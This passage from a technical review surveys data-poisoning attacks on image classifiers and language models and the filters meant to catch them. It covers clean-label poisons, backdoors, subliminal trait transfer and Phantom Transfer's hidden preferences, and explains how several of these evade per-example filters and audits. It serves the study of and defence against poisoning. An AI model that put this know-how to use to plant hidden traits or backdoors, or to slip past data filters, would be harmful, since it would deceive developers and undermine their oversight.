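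Xu and colleagues' main predictor of difficulty is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of clean networks' predictions for an image during training that are correct. On CIFAR-10, they checked 100 networks after each of 40 epochs, which gave 4,000 predictions per image. A defender who doesn't know the correct label can use the share of the most common prediction instead.

In a test on ten images with high EPA and ten with low EPA, the high-EPA images were harder to attack and took about fifty times as much poison for a similar success rate. Poisoning 5% of the data succeeded in 73% of attacks on the high-EPA images, while poisoning 0.1% succeeded in 70% of attacks on the low-EPA images.

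Part of this contrast is less impressive than it looks, because clean networks often misclassify the images with the lowest EPA anyway. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.03 and an attack success rate of 99%, so an attacker who only wanted it misclassified would have had little need for poison. A fairer test compared airplanes that clean networks labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence by the end of training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on those with an average EPA of 0.996, and 91% of the time on those with an average of 0.925. The more vulnerable group had slightly higher final confidence, so final confidence did not help identify vulnerable images.

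EPA doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues add two measures that do. One is the length of the single step, along the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, that is just enough to make a clean network give the target the chosen label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(t;\, \theta_c - \eta\, g_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c)) = y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

where $f$ is the label that the network predicts and $\theta_c$ is the clean network's weights. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels takes 1.3 seconds. The other measure takes the weights after that step and applies the formula that Lu and colleagues derived for the least poison needed to reach a given set of weights. For airplanes it comes to about 0.2% of the data.

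For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. Each measure ranked the pair correctly for eight classes, although the differences were usually small compared with the variation between individual images.

All these predictors work better for groups than for single images, so a high EPA doesn't show that a particular image is safe. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only $-0.14$ for gradient matching, against $-0.51$ for bullseye polytope. EPA failed on Tiny ImageNet. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attacks on the images with the highest EPA and 25% of attacks on those with the lowest, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to produce steady predictions.

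### Exact gradients through training

Gradient matching became popular because nobody could calculate exact gradients through a full training run. Engstrom and colleagues have since made that calculation practical, even for models with billions of weights. Their method, REPLAY, saves the training state at only a few points, then works backwards from the end, rerunning short stretches to recover the states it didn't save. If training has $T$ steps and REPLAY divides each stretch into $k$ parts, the storage grows as $k\log_k T$ and the number of training runs as $1 + \log_k T$. With $k = 10$ and 10,000 steps, REPLAY needs about five runs.

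The exact gradients were of little use at first, and were often infinite. A tiny change to the data can change the course of ordinary training, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the training procedure until the final result varied smoothly with the data.

An indiscriminate attack using these gradients cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Canceling, reduced it only to 91% in the same comparison, although it had lowered accuracy much more in Lu and colleagues' own tests.

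The same calculation works for any smooth measure of the finished network, so it could in principle minimise the loss on one mislabelled target directly. But the method requires repeating a training run exactly, with the same data order and augmentation. An attacker who posts images online doesn't control those choices, so they would still have to make poison that works across many possible runs, as MetaPoison and gradient matching do.

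## Do filters on a network's internal features catch clean-label poisons?

Because a clean-label poison can have normal pixels but abnormal features, several filters score images by their features. These filters catch nearly all the poison from some attacks and hardly any from others, depending largely on whether the attack needs the poison's features to be abnormal.

### Checking labels against neighbours

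Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter aimed at feature collision and convex polytope. For each training image, it finds the $k$ images with the closest feature vectors, $N_k(i)$, and keeps the image only if its own label is the most common label among them:

$$\text{keep } (x_i, y_i) \iff y_i \in \text{mode}\{\,y_j : j \in N_k(i)\,\}$$

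Deep k-NN compares each point's label with its neighbours' labels, whereas the older nearest-neighbour filter deletes isolated points. A ship image altered so that its features resemble a frog's is labelled "ship", but the images around it are labelled "frog".

The filter also needs a $k$ large enough that most of a poison's neighbours aren't other poisons. If five poisons surround one frog and $k$ is 3, a poison's three nearest neighbours may all be poisons, in which case the filter keeps it. If $k$ is 11, at most four of the neighbours can be other poisons, and the frogs outnumber them. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but Peri and colleagues found that a $k$ of one to two times the number of images per class worked well. Accuracy on clean test images fell sharply once $k$ passed four times the class size, because the filter then deleted too many clean images.

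Tests of the filter used only poison sets that had fooled an undefended network: 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex-polytope poisons. The one-class SVM in the table draws a boundary around the features of each class and deletes any example that falls outside it.

| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images lost | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images lost |
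|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centroid in feature space | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

No attack succeeded after deep k-NN cleaned the data. But the network that supplied the features had trained only on clean images, so the poisons still stood out. Shafahi and colleagues had found that a poison's features can stop matching the target's once every layer trains on the poison, so a defender whose only network has already trained on the poison may miss it. The attackers also didn't know about the filter. Peri and colleagues call deep k-NN a strong, simple baseline that shows the need for adaptive attacks, and warn that it may work less well if the poisons don't cluster near the target.

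In a 2026 test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues got much lower catch rates. With $k$ set to the class size, deep k-NN caught on average only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision poisons. The most likely reason is that they capped the change to each pixel, whereas Peri and colleagues only penalised large changes. Under a cap, many poisons probably never got close to the target and stayed near their own class, where they are hard for deep k-NN to detect. This would explain why the number caught rose with the cap and why the attack usually failed even without a defence.

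### Outnumbering the neighbours

Bullseye polytope, which centres the target among its poisons, is harder to filter. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it against deep k-NN on a fine-tuning set of 500 images, 50 per class. With five poisons and $k = 1$, it still succeeded in 20.5% of trials, compared with 6.75% for convex polytope. Raising $k$ to 10 stopped the five-poison attack. With ten poisons, the attack succeeded in 26.5% of trials at $k = 10$, and the rate fell to almost zero only at $k = 22$. At the settings that stopped the attack, the filter deleted 26 to 31 images, most of them clean.

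Deep k-NN fails if the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class. In tests of this case, most poisons passed the filter and the attack still worked. Peri and colleagues had already found that the filter became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than 70% as many images as the others. Copying the images of small classes until all classes were equal in size solved this problem for five poisons.

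Copying doesn't help if the target belongs to no class in the training data, for example when an attacker wants a forbidden object to pass as something harmless. Aghakhani and colleagues used flower photographs as targets for a network that had no flower class. At $k = 50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The filter stopped it only at a $k$ above 150, where it deleted more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

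A centroid filter on the same features ranked the poisons as the most unusual ships, but it had to delete the same share of every class. Removing ten poisons therefore also removed about 90 clean images. With 25 poisons, which made up half of the ship class, deleting 40% of the whole data set lowered the attack's success only from 75% to 70%. Aghakhani and colleagues explain that the remaining poisons have more influence as the filter removes clean images.

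None of these attacks was designed to account for the filters. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker who expected deep k-NN could add more poisons near the first ones to win the vote. They also note that enough poison could shift a small class's centroid towards the poisons.

### Looking for a second group within a class

Two other well-known filters, designed for backdoor attacks, don't compare labels. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned images carry a trigger, such as a small patch, and the trained network misclassifies any image with the same trigger. In the basic version, the attacker also relabels the poisoned images.

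*Activation clustering*, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), trains a network on the suspect data and collects the last-layer features of each class. It reduces them to a few dimensions, giving each image a short vector $z_i$, and uses a standard method called k-means to split the class into the two groups $A$ and $B$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i \in A}\|z_i - \bar z_A\|_2^2 + \sum_{i \in B}\|z_i - \bar z_B\|_2^2$$

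where $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$ are the group averages. The method assumes that the network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a clean image by the features of its class, and a backdoored one by the features of its original class together with the trigger.

K-means divides every class in two whether or not it contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poison. One option is to delete the smaller group. Another is to use the silhouette score to measure how well the groups separate. If an image's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 when the groups are far apart.

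That score can fail to distinguish clean data from contaminated data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images carrying a trigger. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the contaminated ones. The triggers exploited weaknesses in ordinary, unpoisoned networks, so the result is more about the score than about filtering training data.

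*Spectral signatures* score each image by its position along a single direction. The defender trains a network on all the data, takes the features of one class, subtracts their average $\bar f$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most (the top singular vector). Each image's score is

$$s_i = \big|\,(f(x_i) - \bar f)^\top v\,\big|$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the reasoning is that a trigger gives all the poisons a common feature, which dominates the variation within the class.

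The method works under a condition that *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) calls spectral separability. If poison makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class, there must be a score threshold with fewer than $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and fewer than $\varepsilon$ of the poisons below it. With 10% poison, for example, more than 90% of the poisons must score above the threshold and more than 90% of the clean images must score below it.

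Poison can be far from the clean images and still fail this condition. Suppose the clean features of a class have a variance of 20 along their top direction, perhaps because backgrounds differ, and a variance of 1 along another direction $u$. The attacker poisons 10% of the class by moving those images 6 units along $u$. The two groups then hardly overlap along $u$, but the poison raises the variance there only to $1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 6^2 \approx 4.2$. The top direction still follows the backgrounds, so the scores don't separate the poison from the clean images. The attacker would have to move the poison about 14.5 units before $u$ became the top direction.

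### Poisoned and clean features need not separate

Both methods assume that, in a network trained on poisoned data, the poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in feature space, while every other class forms a single cluster. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this the latent separability assumption and confirms the pattern for a wide range of existing backdoor attacks. Some later filters built on this assumption had reportedly caught nearly all the poison with almost no false alarms.

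They then designed backdoor attacks that avoid this pattern. They assumed an attacker who knows how these filters work but controls only a small part of the training data, not the training process. The attacks succeeded at a high rate with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images, and they evaded the existing filters of this type. Earlier attacks with the same aim had required control of the training process.

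Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned and clean images usually separate in a network's internal features. The network may learn a signal for the trigger so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task. Neither is necessary for a backdoor to work. Their attacks include some images that carry a weakened trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network can fit the data only by combining the trigger with the rest of the image. The attacks are not clean-label, because the other poisoned images have wrong labels that a human inspector might notice.

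Activation clustering can also fail against clean-label backdoors that nobody designed to evade it. In Han and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of one such attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, though accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. It had almost no effect on three versions of another attack, Wicked Oddities, whose success rates stayed between 89% and 94%. Wicked Oddities differs from Narcissus mainly in choosing which images of the target class to poison.

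### Why gradient-matched poison has ordinary neighbours

A collision works only if the poison lies near the target, where deep k-NN can detect it. Gradient matching doesn't depend on the poison's position in the same way.

The difference comes from how many layers train. If only the final layer trains, an image's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by a factor that depends on its label and the current prediction. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) points out that imitating the mislabelled target's gradient then means imitating its features. If every layer trains, only the poisons' combined gradient has to match the direction of the target's gradient, so no single poison has to resemble the target.

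Geiping and colleagues examined the internal features of a network trained on their poisons. The poisons lay about as far from their class centroid as clean images did, and they had not moved close to the target. An outlier filter therefore did little better than random deletion, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. In a class of 5,000 images that included 2,000 poisons, deleting the 500 most unusual images removed 248 poisons, compared with 200 expected by chance. Deleting 1,000 removed 467, compared with 400 by chance.

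Yang and colleagues compared several filters on 100 existing sets of 500 gradient-matching poisons, with pixel changes limited to 8 levels. EPIC is their own method, and the percentages after its name set how many images it examines at a time. Deep k-NN was too slow for the longer training.

| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs | Accuracy | Attack success, 200 epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
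| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 10% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 30% | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Deep k-NN hardly helped, as expected from the geometry. Spectral signatures and activation clustering did better than Geiping and colleagues' near-random result would suggest, but Geiping and colleagues used four times as much poison, twice the pixel limit and a different filter. A filter can also stop an attack without finding most of its poison.

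### Dropping examples whose gradients stand alone

Yang and colleagues found that a small share of the poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed. They trained on different combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest set that still worked. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, this was about 8% of them, or 40 images. For bullseye polytope with frozen features, it was about 90%. Their explanation is that, with such small pixel changes, few images can imitate a gradient with millions of entries, while many can imitate a much shorter list of features.

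They also found that the gradients of these effective poisons drift away from the rest of their class early in training. Each poison starts from a different photograph, and its gradient moves towards the target's by a different path, so the effective poisons also end up far from one another. The ineffective ones stay in larger groups.

EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) looks for examples isolated in this way. After an initial period of normal training, it repeats the following steps every few epochs for each class:

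1. Calculate a gradient $g_i$ for every image. To save time, this is the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, not all the weights.
2. Choose a set $S$ of representative images, called medoids, whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the whole class:
$$\min_{S}\;\sum_i \min_{j \in S}\|g_i - g_j\|_2$$
The size of $S$ is fixed, usually at 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid.
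4. Delete each medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself, then carry on training.

Suppose a class has gradients at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5 on a line, and EPIC chooses two medoids. One will be among the first four gradients and the other will be at 5. No other gradient is grouped with the one at 5, so EPIC deletes that example. If a second poison had a gradient at 5.1, the two would form a group and EPIC would keep both.

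The method needs no clean network, and it worked against several attacks. With frozen features, it cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 86% to 1% and of feature collision from 40% to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut bullseye polytope's success rate from 40% to 0%, but accuracy also fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the images with the highest loss, but this removed more clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. This is further evidence against using loss filters for attacks of this kind.

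In Han and colleagues' tests on gradient-matching data, EPIC removed about 40% of all images but only 57 to 60 of the 500 poisons. Random deletion would have removed about 200. EPIC may still have removed the effective poisons, since Yang and colleagues predict that the ineffective ones will stay in large groups, but Han and colleagues didn't check this.

Yang and colleagues' formal model assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but their experiments did not test attacks designed to evade it. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients form clusters. They argue that optimising for this throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave the choice of starting images for future work. The low success rates in the table may therefore not hold for such an attacker.

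### Starting from examples known to be clean or poisoned

Many defences assume that the defender already has some clean data to compare the rest with. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed in *META-SIFT* that one detector caught 99.95% of poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was replaced with a poisoned image.

A defender without a trusted source of clean images could try to find some automatically by selecting the images with the least suspicious scores. Zeng and colleagues tested five scoring rules on published attacks that were not designed to evade those rules. For four of the rules, the table shows the percentage of selected images that were clean.

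| Selection rule | Feature collision | Narcissus backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 90% | 90% |
| Closest to the class average in pixels | 90% | 90% |
| Closest to a typical class image reconstructed from the trained network | 73% | 0% |
| Lowest spectral score | 87% | 94% |
| Training loss | 92% | 82% |

Pixel distance did no better than chance, as expected for such small changes. The spectral rule did slightly worse than chance on feature collision, scoring these poisons as a little more typical than clean images. The rule based on a reconstructed image did worst. On Narcissus, it selected only poisoned images as clean, because a network trained on the poison had learned to treat it as the most typical example of its class.

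Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other:

$$\max_{S \subset D}\; L\big(\hat\theta(S);\, D \setminus S\big), \qquad \hat\theta(S) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; S)$$

Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned data follow a different distribution from clean data, so a model trained on the clean part will do badly on the rest. Zeng and colleagues report that it selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. But they base the assumption on existing attacks, and an attacker who made poison that a clean model predicts well would undermine it. Selecting a small clean set is also much easier than finding all the poison. When Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to delete the 1,000 most suspicious images, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisons on average.

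Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, also uses examples known to be poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, an expert has verified 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisons. A network trained on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, turns every image into a feature vector $z$. SAGE then estimates how likely image $i$ is to be poisoned from its similarity to the verified set $G$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\cos(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\cos(z_i, z_j)}}$$

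Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes images that score 0.5 or more. It doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 verified examples, which are far too few to train a classifier. The next table shows average results with a pixel limit of 16 levels and 500 poisons. Each cell gives the number of poisons caught, then the total number of images deleted.

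| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 497 of 769 | 496 of 832 | 480 of 897 |
| Deep k-NN | 85 of 273 | 176 of 363 | 39 of 225 |
| Meta-Sift | 42 of 1,000 | 84 of 1,000 | 51 of 1,000 |
| EPIC | 454 of 9,190 | 481 of 9,237 | 60 of 20,174 |

With SAGE, the attacks succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, and it found gradient-matched poisons almost as easily as collisions. In the gradient-matching tests, every defence lowered accuracy by about four to seven points, even deep k-NN, which deleted less than 0.5% of the data. Deleting so little data shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so training may have differed between the defended and undefended networks. That could also explain some of the fall in attack success, which makes the success rates less informative for gradient matching than the number of poisons caught.

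SAGE's advantage depends on having those two verified poisons. At 1% poison, an expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two, and recognise poisons that professional annotators usually miss. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE caught only about half of the poisons, though bullseye polytope's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

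The attackers in these tests didn't know about SAGE. Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but didn't run any. An attacker who knew about SAGE still wouldn't know which examples the expert had verified, but could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that finding two of them would no longer help to find the rest. This might weaken the attack, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

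### A filter tested against an attacker who knows it

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested adaptive attacks. Their filter cleans datasets of images paired with text, such as captions, before training. The attacks they studied include clean-label poisons and pairs with false captions. They reason that a small amount of poison must have a strong combined effect on training, which may leave patterns across the data even when each pair looks plausible.

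TraceGuard measures six such patterns using existing image and text networks. One, for instance, takes the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and checks whether their captions resemble its own:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} e(c_i)^\top e(c_j)$$

where $e(c)$ is a vector that represents caption $c$. A low value means that similar images have different captions, much as deep k-NN looks for neighbours with different labels. Other measurements look for phrases that recur across the collection, or for a single phrase whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard combines the six measurements into five rankings, counts how many place an example in their top 10%, and uses this agreement to decide which examples to delete and how many.

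Across 19 fixed attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.44% of the poisons and 5.38% of the clean examples. The best competing filter removed 46.90% of the poisons and 23.04% of the clean examples. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had cleaned, the success measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks.

Removing most of the poisons didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing every poison would have cut it to 1.55%, so the few that remained were enough for the attack to work. In tests of another attack, BadCLIP++, the filter missed the poison at all four tested poison rates below 5%. It also deleted 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean collection that mixed several sources.

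In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew exactly how TraceGuard worked and could change the images, the wording or both. When the attacker changed only the wording, TraceGuard still caught every poison from two of the attacks. For a third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons caught from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Changing both images and wording in BadCLIP++ reduced the share caught to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success without a filter from 87.40% to 8.07%.

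## Does filtering text for language models meet the same limit?

Filters on language-model data face much the same limit, because text can have a harmful influence on a model even when every example passes inspection. Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on pairs of prompts and answers, which strangers may have written or another model may have generated. The pairs have no classes, so a filter has no class centroid to measure from. It has to measure how typical a pair is with another language model or with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. A defender also cannot calculate the worst text that such a filter would accept, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues could do this for points inside a sphere and slab.

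### Anomaly detectors on fine-tuning text

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones about mathematics. The attacker wanted the fine-tuned model to leak other contributors' data, but the poison looked like ordinary mathematical text. Furukawa and Oprea tested ten configurations: three anomaly detectors, each run on the prompts, the answers and both together, and a language model that judged each prompt-answer pair.

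They scored each one by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall $R$, the share of the poison that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and low if either precision or recall is low. The best filter had an F1 of 0.378. It missed about 61% of the poison (recall 0.388), and 63% of what it flagged was benign (precision 0.369). Five of the ten configurations found no poison. Another had a slightly higher recall than the best filter, 0.400, but its precision was 0.020 and its F1 was 0.038. Poison made up 2% of the data, so this was no better than flagging examples at random.

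The best filter examined only the answers. The same detector found nothing when it examined only the prompts, and a defender without labelled poison could not have known which of the two to examine.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These detectors at least had a benign majority to compare the poison with. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, all the data may carry the influence, and there need not be an attacker. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data about something unrelated, and a "student" model acquires the trait by training on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

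1. Give the teacher a system prompt, or standing instruction, that says it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the teacher's system prompt.
5. Ask the student in 50 different ways about its favourite animal.

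*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before when their teacher model favored owls. Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

A list of numbers has little meaning to inspect, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They had the teacher model paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, then kept only paraphrases that did not mention its preferred animal and that a language model judged at least almost perfectly faithful. Student models whose teacher preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but small or not significant for three other animals.

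The effect was nearly as strong, at 18.1 points, when the sentences criticised dolphins. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. No human readers checked the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain, but a filter that checked each sentence for bias would probably have deleted few of them.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. According to Madl (2026) in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the theorem says that a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

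The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J_x$ describe how the outputs for input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J_x\Delta$, and the student's first step $d$ is proportional to the average of $J_x^\top J_x\Delta$. Its component in the teacher's direction is therefore proportional to

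$$\Delta^\top d \;\approx\; \text{average}_x\,\|J_x\Delta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

This is zero only if the teacher's new weights do not change its outputs on those inputs. The argument applies to inputs on any topic.

Madl repeats a small experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs. A student network with the same random starting weights then learns only to copy the teacher's other outputs on random noise. The student classifies digits well above chance, although it never trained on any.

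The theorem doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas a teacher with a system prompt may have the same weights as the student. It therefore only partly explains transfer between language models and doesn't guarantee it.

In practice, transfer often fails. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, a medium-sized add-on raised the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the largest one they tried raised it only to 10.3%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The share also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, although the digit experiment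 shows that a similar effect can occur without it.

### Poison that crosses between models

Subliminal learning also usually fails to transfer between different model families, which would make it a poor tool for many attackers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a related poisoning attack that works across families and gives the trained model a hidden liking for a chosen subject. They conclude that defenders can't rely on data-level defences to stop sophisticated poisoning, even if they know exactly how the attack works.

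None of the 11 defences tested stopped the poisoning consistently. Filters based on word frequencies or a language model's judgement flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, similar to the share of clean examples they flagged. Similar language-model judges caught every poisoned example in five other data sets, so the filters weren't simply weak. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, applied to text embeddings, also failed. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison stopped one of four attacks.

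Most of these data sets contained only poisoned examples, so they lacked the clean majority that outlier filters assume. By contrast, the attacks on linear classifiers and image networks usually poisoned 1% to 3% of the data. A fully poisoned set is still realistic when a single model generates all the data.

Filters may still stop cruder attacks, but Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing them with audits of the trained model and with white-box methods, which examine its internal workings. Their own audits only partly succeeded. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of models with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished these models from the clean one. Questioning worked much less well when the trait appeared only after a trigger.

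### How weak signals add up

The common difficulty in the linear, image and text cases is that a test of one example can miss a pattern that the whole set carries. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured such a pattern in text. For an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$, they compare its log-probability under the teacher's biased system prompt $s_b$ with its average log-probability under $K$ neutral prompts $s_k$:

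$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid s_b, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r \mid s_k, p)$$

They prove that this gap is positive on average for text the biased teacher writes, as long as the biased prompt changes the probabilities of its answers at all. The gap can be negative for any single answer.

Suppose the gap averages 0.1 in biased data and 0 in neutral data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A filter that deletes the highest-scoring 5% of neutral examples would delete only about 6% of the biased ones. But the average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01, so anyone who knew what to measure could easily detect the bias in the whole set.

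The training results are consistent with this. At the starting weights, an example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that example moved the model towards the trait. Liu and colleagues then sorted the examples by gap into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway, but the results show that weak effects accumulate over training instead of cancelling out.

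The pattern need not come from a teacher. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and changed their favourite animal just by excluding some of the numbers from the training loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models and even between training runs.

### Examining the whole data set

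Several responses from 2026 succeed by testing the data set as a whole instead of individual examples, as TraceGuard did for captioned images. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) identify the hidden subject of data like Draganov and colleagues'. They embed each answer, subtract the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and average the differences over the data set. Averaging cancels much of the variation between answers and leaves what they have in common. They then find the 20 topics closest to this average in a list of 780.

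When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the teacher, these 20 topics included one related to the hidden subject in 97% of cases and wrongly pointed to another tested subject in 7%. When the defender didn't know the teacher and used other models' answers, the figures were 57% and 11%. The closest topics often reveal only a broad category, such as religion instead of Catholicism. The data sets were also fully poisoned and had one bias each, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a small amount of poisoned data.

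A defender can also try to predict what the data will do before training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's internal response to the examples and adds this average to the model's internal state while it answers test questions. For one data set, the method predicted that a preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. Keyword checks and a language model's judgement had detected nothing. For Ronald Reagan, the method predicted only 22.0%, but the figure after training was 98.4%. It also predicted a rise for New York City, but the preference fell sharply. The paper reports the best result from a range of strengths for the added average, and a defender couldn't choose the best strength without already knowing the effect of training.

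If one teacher has produced several data sets, a defender may be able to find its trait without guessing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on each data set and compare the changes in its weights. They assume that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount each time, while useful skills vary with the task. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

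$$\hat u \;\propto\; S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ describes how the changes vary between data sets. In effect, the formula divides each independent component's average by its variance. If the trait has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it gets a weight of 25. A skill with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 gets only 0.56.

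In tests with ten tasks, removing this direction suppressed animal preferences and barely reduced task performance. Greatly exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait to a defender who didn't know it. Egan and colleagues tested only one model and only animal preferences. The method also can't help a defender who has only one data set.

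### Tracing the trait back to the data

Data attribution estimates how much each part of the training data contributed to a behaviour, regardless of the text's content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested it on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three models and three animals per model. Their best attribution method approximates the kind of influence calculation that Koh and Liang used on images. It scores every token (the unit of text a model processes), and the defender can exclude the highest-scoring tokens from the training loss.

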